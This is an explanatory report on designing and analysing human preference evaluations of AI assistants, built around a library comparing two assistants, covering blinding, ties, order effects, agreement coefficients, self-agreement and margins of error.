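Twelve agents make 66 possible pairs, so there were only about 33 votes per pair, which is rather few for such a conclusion. Agents of similar quality could change places in the ranking by chance. The arena also differed from fixed benchmarks in both its tasks and its scoring. Fixed benchmarks usually score agents on whether they completed the task, while the arena scored them on people's preferences. The reversals are a good reason not to choose an agent from a fixed benchmark alone, but we can't tell from them whether the tasks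 or the scoring caused the difference.

The library can split its comparisons between judges' own requests and shared ones. Each of the 40 judges brings five requests of their own and also judges five from a set of 50 that staff collected at the desk. Each shared request then gets four judges, so the library can check whether they agree. Staff can also keep the shared requests unpublished and reuse them next year. Because judges don't have the need behind a shared request themselves, the library should show them the circumstances it recorded.

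Staff should draw the shared requests at random from the records, so that common requests appear more often than rare ones. But some qualities need extra requests. In HUMAINE, participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. Most participants chose to talk about things like health, sport and cooking, and an ordinary conversation about a recipe gives a model little opportunity to be untrustworthy, so the ties don't show that people trust all the models equally. Petrova and colleagues accept that the models may have been similarly safe, but they recommend scenarios designed to bring out any differences in these qualities.

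The library has the same problem with availability. If most of the books patrons ask about are on the shelf, an assistant that always says "available" will look accurate. Staff should add requests for books that are on loan and report the results for those requests separately, since including them in the total would make B's win rate depend on how many staff added.

GDPval gives a reason to keep the patrons' original wording. Its tasks come with full instructions, which patrons rarely write. When the team removed some of the context, leaving prompts at 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed. If staff rewrite every request as a clear paragraph, an assistant that copes with vague requests like "old newspapers" could lose to a worse one.

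### Single answers and whole sessions

A library patron who types "old newspapers" will usually need to send a second message. If system A first asks which town she means, while system B immediately lists databases, a judge who sees only the first answers may well prefer B, even if A's question leads the patron to the right newspaper sooner.

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) argues for judging the interaction as well as the output. Its framework, HALIE, covers both the process and the final result, both the user's experience and outside raters' opinions, and both quality and feelings such as enjoyment and ownership. The researchers had people work with four language models on five tasks: conversation, question answering, crosswords, summarising and inventing metaphors. Models that performed better on their own did not always perform better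 with a person. All four models are now obsolete, and newer ones may behave differently, but the reason for testing models both alone and with people still holds.

More recently, Wang and colleagues studied votes on computer-using agents and found that people mainly preferred the agent that got the task right. People also favoured agents that interacted well with them and corrected their own mistakes, even when the agents completed a similar amount of the task. Somebody who saw only the finished file would have missed the interactions and the corrections.

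Two whole conversations are hard to compare because their content diverges. If one assistant gives a short fact and the other a long tutorial, the person will naturally ask them different things next. HUMAINE avoids this by sending each of the participant's messages to both models, which is fair in the sense that both receive the same words. But if A asks "Which town?" and B doesn't, the reply "Whitby" answers A's question and may be unclear to B. In effect, the method penalises assistants for taking the conversation in a direction the other didn't.

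Alternatively, each patron can use one assistant until they have what they need, and then the other. If the request is the same, the second assistant has an unfair advantage, because the patron already knows about the microfilm in the basement. The library can give each patron two different requests of similar difficulty, have half the patrons start with A, and swap the requests between assistants so that neither always gets the easier one. Sessions take longer than judging single answers, so the library will get fewer judgements for the same money. It could reserve sessions for requests that usually take several messages and use single answers for the rest.

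### Choosing, rating and ranking

A judge can rate each answer on a scale, such as 1 to 10, instead of choosing between two answers. People use such scales differently, so one judge's 5 may be another's 7. A side-by-side comparison largely avoids this problem because the same judge assesses both answers. Judges can also rank several answers at once. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, and the judge reads each answer only once, but it is hard to keep four long answers in mind.

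A choice doesn't record how much better the winner was. This matters when one system is usually a little better and occasionally much worse. Imagine ten requests on which the judges are perfectly consistent:

| Requests | Rating of A | Rating of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ordinary requests | 6 | 7 | B |
| 4 requests where B names the wrong source | 9 | 3 | A |
| Result over all 10 | Average 7.2 | Average 5.4 | B wins 60% |

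B wins the vote, but A has a much higher average rating. Which result the library should use depends on how serious the harm is in those four cases. The vote is a reasonable guide if patrons lose only a moment, but the average is better if they travel to another town for a newspaper that isn't there. A compromise is to let judges say whether an answer is "slightly" or "much" better.

Patwardhan and colleagues dealt with this by asking new experts how badly GPT-5 had done in the comparisons it lost. The experts most often judged the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time. About 3% of all ratings were for catastrophic failures, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's.

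Ratings and choices can also conflict because people notice different things when they see options side by side than when they see one alone. Christopher Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second. People who saw only one offered $24 for the first or $20 for the second, so the order reversed. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

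The library should have judges compare answers side by side on things that matter but are hard to judge in isolation. Someone who buys the dictionary will care about the missing entries later, even though they couldn't have judged the number in the shop. Similarly, if B's reading list has four books and A's has nine, a side-by-side comparison makes the difference visible. But it also reveals trivial differences, such as a slightly friendlier greeting that no patron would notice in a single answer. Because patrons normally see one answer at a time, the library should also check a sample of separate ratings to see whether patrons find each answer acceptable on its own.

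Bansal, Dang and Grover found the same kind of conflict with AI answers in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). Preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with direct comparisons about 60% of the time, for both human and AI judges. Some of that disagreement is probably harmless, because a judge who rates both answers 5 may still lean towards one. But the human judges also applied different standards, giving higher ratings to denser answers and favouring accuracy when they compared answers directly. A model trained on rankings also beat one trained on ratings when the evaluation used comparisons, but not when it used ratings. So testing a system with the feedback format used to train it may give it an advantage.

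The wording needs as much care as the format, but an evaluator can't fix vague wording just by adding rules. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who defined television violence in such detail that raters agreed closely, but the definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Hardly any viewer would have grouped them together. The library should define what a judge can check, such as availability, and ask the overall question in ordinary language. A practice round will show whether patrons understand it.

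### Questionnaires after use

When the library wants an opinion on the assistant as a whole after a fortnight's use, a questionnaire suits this better than a vote on single answers. The best known is the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke published in 1996. It has ten statements that people mark from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex".

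Each odd-numbered statement is worth its answer minus 1, and each even-numbered statement is worth 5 minus its answer, so every statement contributes 0 to 4 points. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100, which isn't a percentage. A patron who answers 4, 2, 4, 1, 4, 2, 5, 2, 4, 2 earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 16 points on the odd statements and 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 16 on the even ones, for a score of 32 × 2.5 = 80. Jeff Sauro's analysis of about 500 studies found an average of 68, so 80 is good and 50 is poor.

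None of the ten statements is about whether what the system says is true. Brooke was writing about software whose users could generally see whether it had done its job. An assistant that pleasantly and quickly directs patrons to the wrong shelf could score 80 if they rate it before they reach the shelf.

A longer questionnaire doesn't necessarily give more information. In HUMAINE's pilot study, 514 Americans used six models for everyday tasks, such as planning meals and choosing gifts, and rated them on 30 qualities. Petrova and colleagues expected the ratings to separate into five broad factors, but ratings of effectiveness and reasoning moved together too closely for the analysis to separate them. The estimated correlation between the two was 1.006, above the possible maximum of 1. The team reduced the 30 qualities to four. The cause is probably the halo effect, in which case the 30 questions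 mostly measure how much people like a model overall.

### Blinding

Judges should not know which system wrote which answer. Patrons who like the current assistant may vote for it out of loyalty, and staff who chose B may want it to win. Even with the names removed, an answer's style can reveal which system wrote it. GDPval's team removed model names from files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The team left the text alone because editing it would have changed what the experts were judging.

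The library should show both answers in the same plain frame, without A's usual colours or logo. It should remove any greeting that contains the assistant's name but leave the rest of the text as patrons would see it. Speed is harder to handle because it can reveal which system wrote an answer, but patrons at a busy desk also care about it. In HUMAINE, the answers appeared on screen as the models wrote them, so participants could see which one was faster. If the library wants speed to count, it should keep the real delays. Otherwise, it should show both answers at the same time.

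At the end, staff can ask each patron to guess which answers came from the current assistant. If the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. If patrons are usually right, the library should check whether those who guessed correctly voted differently from the rest.

### Ties and two bad answers

A judge who can't see a difference should be able to say so, because a forced choice turns indifference into a random vote or, worse, a vote for whatever caught the eye. An evaluator then has to decide how to count the ties. Suppose the library's judges prefer B in 160 comparisons and A in 120, and declare a tie in the other 120. All of the following figures are correct:

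- B wins 40% of all comparisons.
- B wins 55% if a tie counts as half a win.
- B wins 57% of the comparisons that had a winner.
- B wins or ties in 70%.

If assistant A wins or ties in 60% of its comparisons with assistant B, B can also win or tie in well over half of them, because ties count for both. GDPval's public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a figure for wins plus ties, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 was wins plus ties, so experts preferred the human's work in the other 52.4%. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 84.9%, which leaves 15.1% for the human, so the model won more often than it lost unless at least about 70% of the comparisons were ties. Readers should check whether a preference result includes ties before comparing it with another.

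Ties can also show what decides the overall vote. HUMAINE's participants aged 18 to 34 called 32% of comparisons a tie on task performance but only 9.7% a tie overall, so in at least 22% of comparisons they picked an overall winner while rating the two models equal at the task. For participants aged 55 and over, the figure is at least 26%. Communication style may have decided many of those votes, since every age group called a tie on it in only 17% to 20% of comparisons.

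Judges should have separate options for "both are good" and "both are bad". Of the library's 120 ties, 72 might be cases where neither answer was useful. That would be 18% of all requests, but B's win rate would be the same if there were none. A library that saw only the win rate would choose between the two assistants, when perhaps it should consider whether to buy either.

### The order of the answers

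Judges may favour an answer because of where it appears. Suppose assistants A and B are identical, but judges pick the answer they see first 55% of the time. If the library always shows B first, B would win 220 of 400 comparisons, which is the result the library got.

The remedy is to show B first in half the comparisons and second in the other half. The effect then helps each assistant equally often, and comparing the two halves also measures it:

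| | B's wins when first | B's wins when second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical assistants, B always first | 220 of 400 (55%) | none shown | 55% |
| Identical assistants, balanced order | 110 of 200 (55%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 50% |
| B really preferred, balanced order | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 55% |

In a balanced design, the average of B's two rates estimates its win rate without the order effect, and half the difference between them estimates the order effect. In the last row these are 55% and 5 percentage points. This assumes that being first adds the same amount to either assistant's win rate, which is only roughly true because position should matter most when judges can hardly tell the answers apart.

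Balancing the order removes the bias but doesn't recover the votes that position decided. With identical assistants, the first answer could win 55% of the time because judges pick it automatically in 10% of comparisons and split evenly in the rest. In a balanced order, those automatic votes are split equally between A and B, which pulls the result towards 50%. If the assistants differed, a measured win rate of 55% would then mean 55.6% among the votes that people thought about. The difference is small here, but if half the votes were automatic, a true 60% would be measured as 55%.

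Flipping a coin for each comparison balances the order only approximately. With ten comparisons per judge, it's better to put B on the left in five of them, chosen at random for each judge, so that a judge who always clicks on the left gives each assistant five votes. The library should also shuffle the requests for each judge. Otherwise the same requests always come last, when judges are tired and read least carefully.

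## Checking that the judgements are consistent

The library now has 400 judgements, 220 of them for B. Before turning them into a score, staff should check whether different judges agree about the same two answers, and whether each judge would make the same choice again. Staff can compare judges using the 50 shared requests, but they have to show judges some pairs a second time to check whether they repeat their choices.

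### Agreement beyond chance

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which two judges give the same judgement. Suppose two librarians compare A's and B's answers to the same 100 requests, without ties, and each picks B 60 times:

| | Second librarian picks B | Second librarian picks A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First librarian picks B | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First librarian picks A | 15 | 25 | 40 |
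| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 requests, or 70%, but they would often have agreed by chance. If each picked B at random 60% of the time, both would pick B in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and both A in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they would agree 52% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the largest amount above chance that was possible:

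κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Chance agreement depends on how many answers are possible, so agreement percentages from different tasks aren't comparable. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers use people to evaluate long texts, two coders classified the same papers and agreed only 53% of the time, but their kappa was 0.46, higher than the librarians'. Agreement of 53% and a kappa of 0.46 imply chance agreement of about 13%, presumably because many of the questions had more than two possible answers.

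Cohen's kappa works for two judges who see the same items. The library's shared requests have four judges each, drawn from 40 people, so few pairs of judges have much in common. *Krippendorff's alpha* handles any number of judges and copes with gaps. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The two librarians disagreed on 30% of requests. Together they made 200 choices, 120 for B and 80 for A, and two choices drawn at random from those 200 would differ 48.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30 / 0.482 = 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size. If judges say whether an answer is "slightly" or "much" better, an analyst can treat "B slightly" against "B much" as a smaller disagreement than "A much" against "B much".

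Kraus and Kroll recommend alpha when judges don't all see the same items, and they advise against using percentage agreement. The percentage is still worth reporting next to the coefficient, because coefficients can mislead when used alone and most readers can picture 70 out of 100 more easily than 0.375.

### Low kappa with high agreement

Suppose the two librarians check whether 100 answers state a book's availability correctly. Each says "correct" 95 times. They agree on 92 answers, calling 91 correct and one wrong. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. This is less than half their kappa for the overall choice, even though they agreed far more often here.

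Kappa is low here because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, which leaves little room to do better. The two people agreed on only one of the nine answers that either of them called wrong, so the low kappa reflects a real problem, even though it seems unfair to people who checked the catalogue and didn't guess. The 92% agreement hides this problem, which is serious if the library wants to know how often an assistant misstates availability. Staff should publish the table of counts as well as the coefficient. The low agreement on wrong answers is another reason to include extra requests for books that are on loan.

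Kappa is undefined when both raters put every item in the same category. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, two evaluators assessed 120 chatbot answers about complications of wisdom-tooth surgery. They agreed every time on whether the answer recognised the problem. Because they put all 120 answers in one category, the agreement expected by chance was also 100%, and the formula for kappa became zero divided by zero.

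Something similar happens with ratings on a scale. Researchers often measure agreement on these with the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, 79% of experts' ratings of clarity were favourable, but the intraclass correlation for clarity was −0.18, which the paper interprets as substantial variability among the experts. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of chatbots' advice on health after childbirth, suggests another explanation for low values. Its three experts agreed poorly on correctness and safety, but nearly all the answers scored high. The paper notes that this left only subtle differences to judge. If every answer is good, even small differences in taste between experts can be larger than the differences between answers.

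### What fixed cut-offs hide

Researchers often attach labels to these coefficients. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, for example, calls an intraclass correlation below 0.40 poor and one of 0.75 or more excellent. If the library applied the same labels to kappa, its librarians' kappa of 0.375 would be poor. But with only 100 requests, the 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.56, so another 100 requests could easily change the label.

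How agreement is labelled can also depend on the formula used to calculate it. In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, four doctors rated AI recommendations for 151 patients. The paper describes their agreement as high on Gwet's AC2 (0.704) and acceptable on Krippendorff's alpha (0.633). Both values come from the same ratings, but the two formulas estimate chance agreement differently.

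Above all, a cut-off ignores what the judges were judging. The physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of HealthBench agreed in 77.5% of cases, which gives a kappa of about 0.36, close to that of the two librarians. Disagreement is a problem to solve when physicians are deciding whether an answer meets a written medical criterion, but it may not be when two patrons are choosing which reading list they'd rather have. High agreement isn't always a good sign either, as the study of television violence showed.

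Many evaluations have too few judges to learn much about agreement. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged chatbots' answers on health. ("Reliability" here means the trustworthiness of the answers, not agreement between judges.) Of these studies, 22 used only one or two judges and another 25 used three to five. A study with one judge can't measure agreement, and with two it's hard to tell whether low agreement reflects the task or one unusual judge. The studies most often reported the subjectivity of human evaluation as a limitation. Some also said that judges read the same criterion differently or struggled to tell neighbouring points on a scale apart, and five didn't define the qualities they asked about.

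### Asking the same person twice

Different preferences can explain why two judges disagree, but not why one judge disagrees with herself. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured *self-agreement*, or whether judges make the same choice again, in a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users. Participants compared two answers to a question they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal information and one without. They could rate either answer as slightly or much better, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

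| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All repeats | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The low rates are surprising because these judges knew exactly what they had wanted from each question, and the researchers had used an AI model to select pairs that differed substantially. However, a judge who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" seems to count as having changed sides, so some of the 32% may be hesitation rather than reversal. The gap between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction, but with so few repeats it could be due to chance.

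Self-agreement limits how well anyone can predict a person's choices. Assume that each repeat is an independent choice and that all pairs are equally clear, so that the judge picks her usual favourite with the same probability p every time. She makes the same choice twice if she picks her favourite both times or the other answer both times:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

The solution is p = 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Someone who knew her usual favourite in every pair would still predict only 80% of her individual choices, so a reward model can't be expected to do better.

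If some pairs are clearer than others, the limit on a predictor's accuracy is lower. At the extreme, she always makes the same choice in 36% of pairs and chooses at random in the other 64%. She then repeats her choice in 36% + 32% = 68% of pairs, as before, but even a perfect predictor is right only 68% of the time. The limit is therefore between 68% and 80%, the figure when all pairs are equally clear. If she remembered some of her first choices, she would look more consistent than she is, and the true limit would be lower. If she changed her mind during the three days, a predictor that accounted for this could do better.

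For strong preferences, the same calculation puts the ceiling between 74% and 85%. The researchers' reward model, which they tested only on strong preferences, predicted 72.8% of them, so it may not have much room for improvement.

Like automatic votes for the first answer, inconsistent choices pull win rates towards 50%. Suppose B is the judges' usual favourite in 58% of the library's comparisons, and the judges pick their usual favourite 80% of the time. B then wins 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 55% of comparisons. The library's result may therefore understate how often its judges favour B.

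To measure self-agreement, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, preferably in another session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats before estimating an individual's consistency. Each library judge makes only ten comparisons, but the library can still estimate self-agreement for the group. If each of the 40 judges repeats two comparisons a week later, the 80 repeats are enough to estimate the group's self-agreement rate to within about ten percentage points. One of each judge's two repeats should keep the original order of the answers and the other should reverse it. If judges change their minds much more often when the order is reversed, the position of the answers is influencing them.

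### Opinions that form when someone asks

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered anyway. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, results shift dramatically when a survey adds the option "I don't know".

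In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme version of this, in which people often lack a complete set of preferences and construct one when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. This is why more people choose a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate. A patron at the library may prefer the shorter answer when she has just queued at the desk and the thorough one on a quiet afternoon.

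A *constructed preference* contains some information, because the patron cares about both speed and thoroughness, but her choice on one day poorly predicts her choice on another. A non-attitude contains no information about what she wants. Many chatbot evaluations are probably less exposed to this problem than political surveys, since judges have two concrete answers in front of them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this and expect the most trouble with questions about values, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

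### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in two existing datasets, both with rating scales that go up to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers used software to find requests with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the changes in people's scores.

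| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs of ratings | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Rate for the median person | 56.4% | 36.7% |

For PRISM, the median person's rate of inconsistency is nearly three times the overall rate. The main reason seems to be that the researchers calculated the two rates from different sets of pairs. In a robustness check on a much larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent, which is close to the median person's rate. The two rates can also differ because people with many pairs count for more in the overall rate but not in the median.

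The larger set probably includes different replies to the same request, which can deserve different scores. That would explain why its rate of inconsistency stays at about 54% to 55% whether the requests are loosely similar or identical. The 19.9% figure is therefore more reliable, although only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind it had identical replies.

The PluriHarms figure is based on 673 observations, but they all come from just seven pairs of requests. In four of the pairs, the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other, so a gap of 15 points could be reasonable. The other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On those, 29% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Large gaps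 were rarer for an innocuous pair of questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%) than for the reactor pair (24%).

The clearest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which a person rated exactly the same reply to the same request from the same model. One person saw "Hello" with the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers sorted the cases by their most likely cause:

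| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The greeting |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | The Kanye West reply, which could seem balanced or evasive |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 (2%) | A chatbot agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

These percentages describe only inconsistent cases, so they can't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also inferred the causes partly from the subject matter, because they couldn't observe what raters were thinking. They classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, reasoning that people have no real preferences about such things. That's plausible, but the link between small talk and non-attitudes then partly results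 from how they classified the ratings. Some of these raters may also have been bored or have misunderstood the scale.

### Does removing inconsistent people help?

In the same paper, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency can change which requests a system learns to treat as harmful. Here they measured inconsistency differently. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random groups of that person's ratings. People with below-average variation on this measure rated requests as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the people with high variation changed whether the majority judged a request harmful for 18.6% of requests.

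This measure is weaker evidence of consistency than the repeated greeting, because some requests within a theme are much worse than others. It would count a person who gives 90 to everything about animals as consistent, and one who distinguishes a mild request from a cruel one as inconsistent. Removing "inconsistent" people could therefore remove those who draw finer distinctions, or those with a more permissive view.

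The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. It comes from a simulation that drew five people at a time and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Seventeen changes amount to 18.6% only if there were about 91 requests. If there were 150, the 18.6% would roughly match the two counts added together, and removing the less consistent half would have changed about 11% of the verdicts. A fair comparison would also remove half the people at random, since some close verdicts would change anyway.

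Ghafouri and colleagues argue against blaming the inconsistency on careless judges, because it persists among people who passed attention checks and varies with the content and wording. Carelessness probably still explains part of it, since someone can pass an attention check and not think much about yet another greeting. Age, education, politics and other recorded traits hardly predict who will be inconsistent, so developers can't screen those people out in advance.

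Random errors average out when there are enough judgements, which is another objection to checking consistency. But errors don't average out if inconsistent people lean in one direction, as they seem to in PluriHarms, or if a certain wording pushes everybody the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that statisticians could build more complicated models to allow for unreliable judges and ambiguous items, but they argue that a missing opinion and an unsettled one need different treatment, which a single allowance for noise doesn't provide. They leave open how common the problem is in other datasets and whether filtering leads to better AI systems.

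The results are most useful to the library for deciding which requests to include. For example, it gains nothing from asking 40 people to compare two greetings. Both datasets consist of ratings, which can vary a lot on a 100-point scale, so the results don't show how unstable side-by-side choices are. But the ten people in the ChatGPT study compared answers side by side, and they still changed about a third of their choices.

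### Why judges disagree

Suppose four judges compare two assistants' answers to the request "something on diabetes for my mum". Assistant A lists three short leaflets, and assistant B recommends a detailed book. Two judges prefer A's answer and two prefer B's. This split has at least four possible explanations, and each should be handled differently.

| Explanation | How to test it | What to do |
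|---|---|---|
| Error: a judge missed that the book is out on loan | Check the catalogue, then show the judge the answers again and ask for a reason | Correct the fact, improve the layout and instructions, or shorten the sessions |
| Real difference: some people want leaflets and others want a book | Repeat the comparison and see whether choices stay stable and fit people's reasons | Keep both opinions and report them by group |
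| Different readings: "help you more" means "faster" to one judge and "more complete" to another | Ask judges what they took the question to mean, then ask a more specific one and see whether agreement rises | Rewrite the question or split it |
| No preference: a judge doesn't care and picks one anyway | Repeat the comparison, change the wording or order, and offer a tie | Record a tie, or leave the item out of any training data |

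Repeating the comparison separates some of these explanations but not all. Judges who have no preference or who made a slip often change their choice. Judges with a real preference usually repeat it, but so do judges who always read "help" as "speed". Staff have to talk to the judges to tell those last two groups apart. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 people about how they interpret the criteria. The library could do this during its pilot, before it freezes the criteria.

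A test of wording needs two versions of a question that mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent. They reject pairing "accurate" with "accurate and complete", because the second version adds a criterion. The library could ask half its judges which answer would "help you more" and the other half which would be "more useful to you". If B's win rate differs between the halves by more than chance would explain, the result depends on the wording. Using different people for each version is easy, but it shows only an average effect. To find out whose choices depend on the wording, the library would have to show the same people both versions a few days apart.

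Many researchers settle disagreements by majority vote or have the judges discuss each case until they agree. Kraus and Kroll describe these as ways of treating disagreement as noise, which makes sense when a question has one correct answer, such as whether a book is available. With matters of taste, a majority vote can make a system look far better than it is. If three out of four judges prefer B on every request, B wins 100% of the requests by majority vote, although a quarter of the judgements favoured A.

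*Counting on Consensus* (2026), an overview of agreement measures, similarly argues that disagreement is not merely noise and that recording who gave each judgement can preserve real differences of opinion. The library should store a code for the judge with every judgement, because it can't recover individual opinions from a majority vote later. If the leaflets and the book both have firm supporters, perhaps the best assistant would ask the patron which they want.

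Staff should not discard every judge who disagrees with the rest. A judge who often sides with the minority may have needs that few other judges share, and patrons with those needs will use the assistant too. Low self-agreement is a better reason to suspect a judge, but staff should check the items first. If most judges change their choice on the same request, the request is more likely to be the cause than the judges are.

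### Dividing up the variation

Kappa and alpha measure how much judges disagree, but they don't show whether the library should recruit more judges or collect more requests. The library can work that out with *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and others developed for educational testing. It treats the judges, items and occasions in a study as samples from all those the evaluator might have used. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each and how much from real differences between the systems.

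Some of this variation does no harm to a comparison. If every judge rates every system, a strict judge lowers all the scores equally and the ranking stays the same. A difficult request does the same if every system answers it. The damage comes from interactions, such as a judge who particularly dislikes one assistant's tone, or a request that happens to suit one assistant. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives a formula for a study in which every judge rates every system on every item:

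G = S / (S + I/n + J/m + R/(n × m))

S is the variance between systems, I is the variance from systems doing better on some items than others, and J is the variance from judges liking some systems more than others. R is the remaining variance, n is the number of items and m is the number of judges. G runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means another sample of judges and items would probably rank the systems similarly.

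Suppose the library compares several assistants and estimates S = 1, I = 2, J = 4 and R = 8 from a pilot. With 10 requests and 4 judges, the three error terms are 2/10 + 4/4 + 8/40 = 1.4, so G = 1 / 2.4 = 0.42. Doubling the requests raises G only to 0.45, while doubling the judges raises it to 0.56. Both options double the number of ratings, but adding judges helps more here because their differing tastes are the larger source of error.

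Averaging several judges' scores can make them much more reliable. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored chatbots' answers about diabetic kidney disease. For empathy, reliability rose from 0.55 for a single rater's scores to 0.86 for the average of all five. More judges also narrow the margin of error around a score, provided their errors are independent.

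Evaluators most easily overlook differences between occasions. If each judge rates each answer once, R includes both the judge's lasting opinion of that answer and their passing mood, and no calculation can separate the two unless judges repeat some of their ratings on another day. If most of R is change from one day to the next, staff should look for causes such as tiredness, vague questions or requests that nobody cares about. If most of R is stable, judges have firm but different opinions about particular answers, and asking the same people again won't make them agree.

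## Turning votes into a score and a margin of error

B won 220 of the library's 400 comparisons, or 55%. Another 40 judges comparing the same two assistants on other requests would probably have produced a slightly different figure, perhaps 53% or 58%. Before the library pays for a switch, staff should work out how far luck could have moved the result, and whether two equally good assistants could have produced it.

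### The margin of error around 55%

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured win rate and the true one. For a win rate p from n independent votes, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) = 0.025

About 95% of sample win rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true win rate. The library's 95% interval is therefore 55% plus or minus 4.9 percentage points, or 50.1% to 59.9%. If staff repeated the evaluation many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true win rate. The library's interval only just excludes 50%, so B seems to be ahead.

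Ties make the interval a little narrower. If 120 of the 400 comparisons had been ties, each counted as half a win, the interval around 55% would have been 50.9% to 59.1%.

The interval accounts only for the chance variation in which judges and requests the library got. If B had always appeared first, or if the question had been vague, more votes would have narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

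### Ten votes from one judge

The formula assumes that the votes are independent, but the library's 400 votes came from only 40 people. A judge who likes short answers will tend to pick the briefer assistant all ten times, so her tenth vote adds less information than a new judge's first vote.

Survey statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one judge's votes are no more alike than votes from different judges, and 1 if each judge always picks the same assistant. When each judge votes m times, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

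design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten votes per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 400 votes give as much information as 400 / 1.9, or about 211, independent votes, and the interval widens to 48.3% to 61.7%. It now includes 50%, so the library can't rule out that patrons like the assistants equally.

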